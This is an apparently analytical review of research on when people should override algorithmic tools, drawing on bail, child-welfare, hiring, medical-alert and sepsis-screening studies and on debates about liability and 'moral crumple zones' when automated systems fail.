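The evidence on race is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change the disparities they measured. This before-and-after comparison can't establish whether screeners' overrides corrected disparities that the score alone would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a bail study in which overrides worsened disparities because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm did, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. Whether an override right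 helps or hurts minorities therefore depends on who uses it.

### When the score predicts the wrong thing

All of these studies need a standard for judging decisions, and people who dislike the results often dispute that standard. A tool predicts one measurable outcome, but the person using it may have good reason to care about other outcomes. An override that looks like an error may therefore be a correct decision based on something the tool doesn't predict.

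The objection is strongest in child welfare. The Allegheny tool estimates the chance of a future removal or another call to the hotline, but a screener also has to consider what the caller said, what resources are available and whether someone investigated the family recently. If a caseworker visited last week about the same complaint, a second visit could be pointless even if a score of 19 is accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a screener can trust the score completely and still not follow it, because the county never expected screeners to obey it in every case.

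It has much less force against the bail study, because the law gives judges in that city a single objective. They are supposed to release most people while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and they may not, for example, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. Some judges might still care more about violence than about missed hearings. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, and the result was much the same when they counted only violent crime. However, the data record arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police are looking, so a judge who allowed for heavy policing in a neighbourhood could look less accurate than they were.

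In hiring, managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. Hoffman and colleagues could check this for only roughly a quarter of the hires, using output per hour, and found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. Managers also have aims that no employer should indulge. The paper cites research on elite professional firms where shared leisure activities were among the strongest influences on who got hired.

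The objection that people override the system to pursue a different aim is sometimes right, but it needs checking each time. Someone who says they were pursuing a different aim should be able to name it, and their overrides should advance it. Where several legitimate aims compete, as in sentencing or child protection, there may be no agreed measure of accuracy, and limiting overrides on grounds of accuracy makes little sense until the institution has decided what it wants.

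### How to ration overrides

The bluntest rule is a cap that lets a judge override at most, say, 5% of recommendations. It would limit the damage from people who override more or less at random. If a system is right 90% of the time on a yes/no question, 100 random overrides will on average fix 10 errors and create 90. A cap might also make people save their overrides for the cases where they have the strongest reasons.

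However, the good and bad judges in the bail study overrode at similar rates, so a cap would have restricted the six or so helpful ones as much as the rest. A cap would also do the most harm when a fault like Allegheny's spreads through a system. More overrides are justified then, but a caseworker who has used up her allowance has to follow a score she knows is wrong, and she could hardly be held responsible for the result.

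Another option is to let people adjust the output slightly but not reject it. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found in experiments that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the same line of research as showing that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control. Allowing only small adjustments limits the loss of accuracy, and it could get better results than a strict rule that people ignore. But it only suits numerical forecasts. You can't slightly adjust a decision to jail someone, and a broken-leg case needs a very large correction. Small changes can also matter a lot near a threshold. If Allegheny's screeners could take one point off a placement score of 18, they could avoid the supervisor.

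Allegheny's rule requires a second approval, which resembles a hard stop in prescribing. The screeners' success with faulty scores suggests that this requirement needn't prevent justified overrides. But a screener needs permission only to leave a high-scoring family alone, not to investigate a low-scoring one. The county has in effect decided that a missed case of abuse is worse than a needless investigation, which may well be the right choice.

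Supervisors may also share the biases of the people they supervise. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend an override to the judge if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. A lighter rule, such as Kentucky's requirement that judges state a reason, takes less time but prevents fewer overrides.

The most appealing idea is to give override rights to people with a good record. Angelova and colleagues don't propose such a licence, but they conclude that no single oversight rule suits everyone and ask how institutions might constrain the least skilled. However, their data show how difficult it would be to identify the people who override well. The average judge handled about 610 cases in almost three and a half years, and the estimates were still generally too imprecise to grade judges individually. The researchers could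 be fairly confident that about 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but not which ones. A doctor who overrides a given alert a few times a year would need several careers to build a usable record. A person's background can't replace that record either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges, but that estimate has a wide margin of error, and years of experience, gender, race and political affiliation were not significant predictors.

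It may be easier to sort overrides by reason than by person. People seem to do well when they spot a missing or incorrect input, so an institution could let them override freely in those cases and require approval when they only want to give more weight to something the system has already counted. The Philadelphia pop-up had a similar exemption for *Pneumocystis*. People would sometimes pick whichever reason avoids the need for approval, so someone would have to check a sample of the stated reasons against the files.

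Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth using, telling them how the people they released later behaved, and adding the useful facts to the algorithm. If the algorithm already accounted for some of the facts that now justify overrides, judges would have fewer good reasons to override it and less excuse for doing so often.

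## The view that institutions and makers should answer for the outcome

Detroit police arrested the wrong man because facial recognition software had matched his face to a suspect's. This was the first known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

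Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the wrong people took the blame. By the chief's own account, the software was wrong 96% of the time. Even if officers caught nine in ten of its errors and kept every correct match, they would still have nearly ten wrong suspects for every four right ones. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had decided to give them such software.

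On this view, the organisations that make, buy and deploy the software should answer for most of the harm it contributes to. A right to override prevents harm only if the person who has it can recognise a bad output and do something about it; otherwise, it mostly shifts blame from everyone else to that person.

### The operators at Three Mile Island

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

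One of her cases involves a disastrous override. In March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as the designers had planned. But a relief valve jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed.

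The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

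The commission had a point, since the damage would have been much smaller if the operators had left the pumps alone. Someone who wants to limit overrides could reasonably cite the accident to argue for pumps that operators can't switch off. But these operators were working from a misleading gauge, and the people who designed the control room were in a much better position to prevent the mistake.

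Aviation rules can produce the same result more formally. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot disengaged. The confused crew stalled the plane, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Under its certification rules the autopilot had not malfunctioned, which left only the pilots to blame.

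Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't think every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients reporting pain. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer.

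### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a legal version of the argument about British doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that doctors will absorb liability the way a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. Yet a doctor might not know, for example, that software recommending insulin is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

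The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. An ordinary negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence than a claim against the maker, which requires the patient to find and prove a defect in software that perhaps nobody fully understands. The doctor's employer usually pays the damages, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault, so the main burden on a hospital doctor is that finding and the distress it causes. One of the paper's authors, who runs clinical AI for a hospital trust, declares himself "a potential liability sink" in the conflict-of-interest statement.

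*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, *BMJ*, 15 May 2026) makes a similar argument. It describes a specialist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. If the specialist accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If the specialist overrides it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and they risk liability for a delayed diagnosis if the software is right.

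Overriding the software immediately takes the doctor extra time and paperwork, while the burden of an unnecessary biopsy falls mostly on the patient. So a doctor who is fairly sure that the software is wrong may still go along with it.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software should stop making recommendations. A diabetes tool could instead predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or heart attack risk, and the doctor and patient could discuss the options. They think doctors should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions made that way. This would help with decisions that depend on the patient's wishes, but it wouldn't help a doctor spot a bad prediction, such as one from a tool that is less accurate for the patient's ethnic group. Lawton and colleagues accept that there would still need to be a remedy against the maker for defective information.

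### Treating AI as a product

The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, wants Parliament to pass legislation that clearly classifies AI systems as products. It called for this on 9 June in *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law could leave NHS and doctors exposed to claims* (2026). The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but the society thinks AI systems will probably fall outside it. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, the society also requested strict liability (liability without proof of negligence) in an accompanying report, inspired by the EU's revised rules.

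The report illustrates this with a GP whose AI tool recommends too high a dose of warfarin. The patient has a haemorrhage and sues the GP. Medical Protection says that the GP keeps clinical responsibility for the prescription but that the developer should also be liable. It also worries that doctors who reject an appropriate output could face allegations of negligence, according to a passage quoted by Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys.

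The society has an interest in this change, which would move costs away from the people it supports, and it may exaggerate how exposed they are. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary, considers a doctor who reasonably relies on an output that turns out to be wrong. The defence will argue that the doctor wasn't negligent, and if the court agrees, the claim fails. The patient would have to claim against the maker instead, under a law that may not cover software. The doctor then bears no liability, and the injured patient may get nothing, which is arguably a better reason for the reform than protecting doctors.

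The government hasn't committed itself. According to Arab48, the health department said that it would review the recommendations and that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, was preparing guidance on AI liability. The Law Commission is separately reviewing product liability, and Medical Protection expected the Commission to open a public consultation in the second half of 2026.

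### Green's case against oversight policies

Making developers liable for defects would do little about an agency that buys a mediocre tool and relies on overworked staff to catch its mistakes. Green mainly criticises the policies that let agencies do this. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

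He first asks whether people can do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving people discretion is a more substantial form of oversight, but they often use it badly. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system, for instance, judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

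None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" oversight, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh other information. Judges can already disagree with the software, and usually do so to the defendant's detriment. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

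Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. His main example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, *State v. Loomis*, about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

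He would put the burden on the agency instead, in two stages:

1. Before using an algorithm, the agency explains in writing why the decision suits one at all, and shows that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If staff are to oversee it, the agency also needs evidence that they can, from experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use it.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the tool without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council agrees.

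The agency would also have to monitor overrides once the tool was in use. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, because he thinks greater accuracy would not make them just.

Most of the evidence for Green's first step has held up reasonably well, and the later bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports it. But a few judges in that study beat the algorithm, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's call screeners caught many faulty scores. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule, although an agency that assumes its staff are an exception should have to prove it.

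A bigger problem with the standard of proof is that Green wants evidence both that the tool improves human decisions and that people can oversee it, and a tool can meet the first requirement but fail the second. In the earlier example, the software is right 90% of the time and clumsy overrides bring the final accuracy down to 86%, so the oversight makes things worse. But if the same staff would be right only 80% of the time without the software, the public is still better off when they use it, even if they oversee it badly. It would be more sensible to let the agency use the tool, but not let it cite the overseers as a safeguard, than to reject the tool altogether.

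### What the person is there to do

People are involved in algorithmic decisions for reasons besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, using "human in the loop" broadly for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. The corrective role covers fixing errors, countering bias and adapting to unusual situations. A person may also provide resilience when the system fails, justify the decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or be accountable for it. Some add friction to slow the process down, or act as an interface between the system and its users. The "stand-in" represents human involvement, and the "warm body" is there mainly to preserve a human job.

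These roles have different requirements. A judge who listens to a defendant and explains the sentence may protect the defendant's dignity even if the judge's overrides make the predictions worse. A person assigned to slow decisions down can succeed without overriding any of them. But a government that wants a person for either reason shouldn't tell the public that the person will catch the software's mistakes. The accountability role is the most troubling, because an institution that gives someone the job of taking the blame is creating a moral crumple zone on purpose.

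Crootof and colleagues think policymakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". These policymakers see that software does something badly, add a person who does it well, and forget that the combination will have problems of its own. Crootof and colleagues would instead regulate the person, the software and the organisation together, and they look to railways and nuclear reactors for lessons. Their argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of AI, since the three disagree about how useful algorithms are and take no joint position on which decisions people should make.

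### Would anyone still be careful?

If the maker, the hospital and the doctor all share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others. The technicians escaped blame for the Therac-25 accidents, but the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the accidents to illustrate "the problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and executives contribute to a failure that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

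Most people who hold this view reply that the operator should still answer for something. Green says operators shouldn't be completely immune, but that their accountability should depend on whether the agency should have been using the tool and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it. A caseworker who approved fifty benefit denials without opening a file would be at fault if she had time to read them, but most of the blame would belong to her managers if the agency had allowed only one minute per case. Medical Protection's GP likewise remains responsible for the prescription. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, goes further and proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

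The written justification Green proposes would also help with the problem of many hands, because it would record that the agency's leaders chose the system and vouched for its oversight. This is a fairly good answer to the objection for public agencies, but a weaker one for a private clinic that buys software from a company whose contract excludes liability. It's unclear how much an operator's accountability should shrink when the system is bad. If it shrinks too much, staff have less reason to check the system's output. Makers and hospitals that face too much liability may hold back tools that would have helped patients.

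### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about fairness, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

- Whether overrides correct more errors than they introduce. If they usually do, professionals have a strong claim to the final say. If they don't, there is a case for limiting overrides, at least where the software is accurate.
- Whether people notice when an output is wrong. A doctor can't use independent judgment on an error they never see, and it would be harsh to blame them for it.
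- How much time people have. A safeguard that works in a ten-minute consultation may be worthless when someone has ten seconds.
- Whether people can use the power they have on paper. Workload, missing information or a disapproving manager could make an override so costly that hardly anyone attempts one.
- What records and liability do to behaviour. They might make people more careful, or they might teach doctors to follow the software and make institutions better at producing paperwork.

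## Whether clinicians override the right alerts

Medication alerts offer the most evidence on whether overrides fix more errors than they introduce. Hospital software logs each alert and what the doctor did next, so researchers can later review the patient's chart and judge whether the doctor was right. Nearly all of these studies concern simple rules rather than AI models. They show how busy professionals treat software that is often wrong, and those professionals might treat a more accurate model differently.

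### How an alert reaches the doctor

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's recorded allergies, other current drugs, kidney function and age. If the order breaks a rule, an alert interrupts the doctor. Most of these alerts are soft stops, which let the doctor cancel the order, change it or carry on. Carrying on usually takes a click or two, and sometimes the doctor must pick a reason from a short list.

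The checks depend on accurate records, which hospitals often don't have. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) describes a severe seafood allergy that someone had entered as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Recorded allergies to heparin or meperidine set off alerts for ordinary saline because the software matched the salt water in the two products. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got a warning about giving both because the software still counted the old one as active.

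### Override rates by type of alert

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards and found that they overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

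The review's ranges are rough. Its lowest override rate, 46.2%, comes from a three-year study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, but that study's abstract gives 73.3%. For interaction alerts, the review gives the highest share of appropriate overrides as 95% in its summary but 84% in its discussion. It's safer to look at individual hospitals, so the table compares the three-year inpatient study with one from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's, which covered July 2016 to April 2017.

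| Alert type | Overridden, intensive care | Overrides judged appropriate, intensive care | Overrides judged appropriate, three-year inpatient study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | not studied |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 2.2% |
| Patient's age | 2.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Duplicate drug | not studied | not studied | 98% |
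| Cheaper or preferred substitute | not studied | not studied | 82.5% |

Overall, reviewers judged 81.6% of the intensive care overrides appropriate, against about 60% in the three-year study. Some rows are based on very few cases. The intensive care reviewers looked at 2,448 overrides, but only 41 involved doses and 21 involved age. Nearly two-thirds of the 2,448 were overrides of warnings about drug combinations that prolong the QT interval (a measure of how long the heart takes to reset between beats). Prolonging it can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

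In the kidney row, 87.5% of overrides were appropriate in one study and 2.2% in the other. An earlier study in intensive care at Brigham and Women's helps to explain the gap. Between 2009 and 2011, when the hospital used software that its own staff had tailored, reviewers judged only 27% of kidney overrides appropriate. In May 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. In the later study, which found 87.5%, half of the kidney overrides were of alerts about electrolytes such as potassium. The old software hadn't issued these alerts, and they rarely mattered. Overrides were more often appropriate because the alerts had become worse, and almost certainly not because doctors had become three times better at judging them.

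### What the appropriate share can and can't show

In the terms of the earlier formula, with *q* and *c* as the shares of right and wrong alerts that doctors override, the share of overrides judged appropriate is

(1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *aq*]

This exceeds one half exactly when (1 − *a*)*c* > *aq*, which is the condition for overrides to improve on accepting every alert. If we trust the reviewers and treat all errors as equally bad, the doctors in both studies did better than they would have by following every alert, although they did worse on alerts about a patient's age.

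Doctors' overrides could easily do more harm than good even if most are appropriate, because ignoring a good alert can be much worse than obeying a bad one. If 81.6% of overrides are appropriate, there are about 4.4 appropriate overrides for each inappropriate one, so overriding does net harm if ignoring a good alert is more than 4.4 times as harmful as obeying a bad one. At 60%, the threshold is 1.5 times. Obeying a bad alert often means prescribing a slightly less convenient drug, while ignoring a good one can lead to a cardiac arrest.

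A high share of appropriate overrides is also weak evidence of skill. If 800 of 1,000 alerts are useless and a doctor dismisses 900 alerts without reading any, on average 720 of those dismissals (80%) will be appropriate. That share looks as good as the intensive care result, even though the doctor has dismissed about 180 of the 200 alerts that mattered.

Reviewers rarely judge the alerts that doctors accepted, which they would also need to do to tell careful doctors from careless ones. There are some signs that doctors do distinguish between alerts. The intensive care staff overrode almost everything else but accepted about 98% of the age alerts, and most of the few they rejected turned out to be sound. In the emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for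 the least sick, and the difference persisted after adjustment for other factors. Faculty overrode alerts less often than residents, who are still in training. None of this establishes that doctors overrode the right alerts.

### How reviewers decide

Reviewers usually work from a list of criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and the experience of a mixed group of clinicians. In the intensive care study, two pharmacists independently read every chart, agreed on 92% of cases, and took unresolved disagreements to a physician. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but they would have agreed just as often if the criteria had been too strict.

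Small changes in the criteria can change the results a great deal. Rehr and colleagues also studied intensive care overrides in 2016, apparently in the same six units. They counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare. By that standard, none of the 15 interaction overrides they examined was appropriate, compared with 82% in the other study. The samples also differed, since Rehr's team looked only at overrides that doctors had labelled "Inaccurate warning", and it's hard for an interaction warning to be literally inaccurate. Even so, the 0% at the bottom of the review's range for interactions comes from those 15 cases.

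Studies of outpatients also disagree. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 68.2% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Poly and colleagues list another study of Boston-area outpatients from the same three years in which 12% were appropriate. Slight's team sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, which if anything should have lowered their result. The quality of the clinicians' decisions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

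Reviewers also have only the chart. If a doctor overrode an alert because of something the patient said and didn't write it down, reviewers may mark a sound decision as an error. This matters for the view that professionals should have the final say, because a chart review is most likely to miss the knowledge that best justifies an override. Reviewers may also mark a poor decision as sound. Many accept "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the monitoring took place.

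### Harm after an override

In the intensive care study, patients did worse after the overrides that pharmacist reviewers called inappropriate, as we would expect if the reviewers' judgments were sound. Researchers looked for adverse drug events, or injuries from the use of a medicine, after the 1,636 overrides in which the patient received the drug. The people grading the injuries did not know which overrides the pharmacists had called inappropriate. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override.

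The figures 16.5 and 2.74 are unweighted averages of the rates for the five alert types, so a handful of overrides of age alerts count as much as roughly 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0 per 100, still nearly a sixfold difference. This suggests that the main finding doesn't depend on the odd averaging.

There were only 56 events, and the graders considered just four definite. The other 52 could have had another cause, such as delirium that came from the illness instead of the drug. In one uncertain case, a patient received trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with two other drugs that triggered or compounded the interaction. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later, but their QT interval had already been dangerously long on admission.

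That case shows a problem with the whole comparison. The pharmacists considered the patient's starting QT interval when judging an override, and the graders counted any QT interval above 500 milliseconds as an injury. A patient who starts near the limit is therefore more likely both to have an override marked inappropriate and to cross the limit afterwards, whatever the doctor does. QT prolongation made up 36 of the 50 events the graders classed as serious. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care, which could be because of drug injuries or because the patients were sicker.

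The study reports only an association, but it is still decent evidence that reviewers can identify the risky overrides. It can't show how many injuries the doctors would have prevented by following the alerts.

### Forcing doctors to comply

Testing whether clinicians override the right alerts requires changing how they respond and tracking what happens to their patients. The Philadelphia trial of the warfarin pop-up did this. Compliance was 57%, compared with 13.5% in the control group, but the trial's details complicate that result.

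Over about six months, the pop-up appeared 194 times, and clinicians dropped the order 111 times. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped it about 26 times, so the pop-up accounted for about 85 of the dropped orders. But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the number of patients spared a risky combination must have been considerably smaller than 85.

However, Strom and Schinnar describe four patients whose treatment went wrong. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, never got the preventive course they should have had. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. These four were about one in 13 of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the pop-up, which is a high rate for a safety measure.

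The researchers found these delays because the ethics board had insisted on monthly checks for unintended consequences. A hospital that installed the same pop-up but tracked only compliance would have missed the delays and judged the pop-up a success.

The board stopped the trial over these four cases without knowing whether the pop-up had prevented any haemorrhages. The trial is good evidence that a hard stop can reduce overrides. The effect faded, but the two groups still differed at the end. However, a hard stop is a poor fit for a drug rule with many exceptions, because it also hinders good overrides.

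### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment matters and the first signs are vague, so hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and raises an alert when the risk looks high. Unlike drug warnings, these predictive alerts aren't triggered by a doctor's order. They are meant to get someone to examine the patient, and that person can override them by continuing with other work.

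Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that Epic, a large maker of hospital record systems, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, the model's area under the curve was 0.63. The model would therefore score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported substantially better performance.

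Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic replied, in part, that a higher alert threshold would cut false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. That's fair, but a higher threshold also misses more cases, and the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks. The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the validation study said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Whether a doctor was right to ignore an alert can therefore depend on which definition of sepsis the reviewer uses.

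Even a much better model would generate mostly false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. If 70 of 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis, a hypothetical model that caught 80% of those cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the other stays would raise 56 true alerts and 186 false ones. A nurse who ignored every alert would be right 77% of the time but would miss 56 patients who might die. The share of overrides that are appropriate is therefore a nearly useless measure of safety for sepsis alerts.

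### Why prompt responses go with better outcomes

A more encouraging result came in 2022 from TREWS, a machine-learning system for spotting sepsis. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality among flagged sepsis patients was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time. This difference alone doesn't establish that confirming alerts saves lives or that ignoring them causes deaths.

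But good staffing may explain both quick confirmation and good outcomes. When a ward is well staffed, clinicians have time to look at the alert, give antibiotics, notice a falling blood pressure and call for help. When they are overwhelmed, all of these happen late. Quick confirmation could therefore be a good indicator of good care even if the alert contributed nothing to that care.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose neither the alert nor its confirmation affects survival, and a well-staffed hospital and a stretched one each have 1,000 flagged patients. The first confirms 80% of alerts in time, and 10% of its patients die. The second confirms 40% in time, and 15% die. Across both hospitals, 140 of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation die (11.7%), compared with 110 of the 800 with late confirmation (13.8%). Mortality is 15% lower after prompt confirmation,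 even though confirmation had no effect.

The TREWS researchers knew about this problem. Roy Adams, a co-author of the study, told Freethink that they had tried to control for as many factors as possible, and they describe the result as an association. But patient records leave out facts such as how busy a nurse was at 3 a.m. The bias could also run the other way. Staff may respond fastest to the patients who look most ill, which would make prompt confirmation seem less useful than it is.

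Randomisation avoids much of this. Arabi and colleagues ran a trial, published online in December 2024, on 45 wards in five hospitals. The software ran on every ward from the start, but its alerts were hidden at first. Every two months, a randomly chosen group of five wards switched them on. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening, after adjustment. Staff were 30% more likely to test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within 12 hours of an alert and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

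The trial randomized when each ward got its alerts, so diligent staff can't explain the result as they might explain the TREWS finding. This is the best evidence here that alerts can help patients even when staff are free to ignore them. It isn't evidence for AI because, according to Critical Care Reviews, the alerts were based on qSOFA, a simple score that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The trial also measured the benefit of having alerts on a ward, not whether staff were wrong to dismiss particular ones. Critical Care Reviews adds that any benefit has to be weighed against false positives and complications from antibiotics.

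How a hospital introduces an alert probably matters as well. To account for this, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026) compared death rates before and after English hospitals adopted sepsis alerts and included interviews about how staff had put them into practice. The before-and-after design avoids comparing quick responders with slow ones, but another change in the same months could be mistaken for an effect of the alert.

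### Nobody has agreed how to measure alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but hardly anyone has defined it precisely enough to measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts for a working definition. They found only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

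The reviews mostly reported measures that are easy to count. Twelve reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. The common measures cannot show whether a doctor overrode alerts out of fatigue or good judgment, because an attentive doctor will also override about 90% of alerts if 90% of them are useless.

Ray and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether fatigue explains why doctors override alerts. They expect a fatigued doctor to ignore all types of alert at similar rates, including the important ones. If doctors reject one type much more than others, they may have misjudged that type, or its design may hide how serious the problem is. By this test, the intensive care staff don't look uniformly fatigued, since they overrode 97% of kidney alerts and 2% of age alerts. Cutting the number of alerts could help overwhelmed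 clinicians, but if clinicians have misjudged a dangerous interaction, fewer warnings about it would make things worse.

They propose measuring a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. This is an improvement because it counts correct overrides as good responses. The decline in the Philadelphia trial, for example, wouldn't qualify as it stands because the investigators measured compliance, and some of the later refusals might have been justified.

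The measure would take a lot of work, since someone has to keep judging responses for months. It could also miss people who were fatigued before anyone took a baseline, probably including many doctors who have used these systems for years. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it yet. For now, hospitals that claim to have reduced alert fatigue have usually shown only a drop in the number of alerts.

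### Filters that learn from past overrides

Removing useless alerts is still a good idea, and machine learning offers an obvious way to do it. A developer trains a model on a hospital's old alerts to predict which alerts doctors will override, using facts such as the drug, the patient's test results and the doctor's specialty. The model then filters new alerts, hiding any whose estimated chance of being overridden is high enough. Doctors get fewer interruptions, and the override rate drops.

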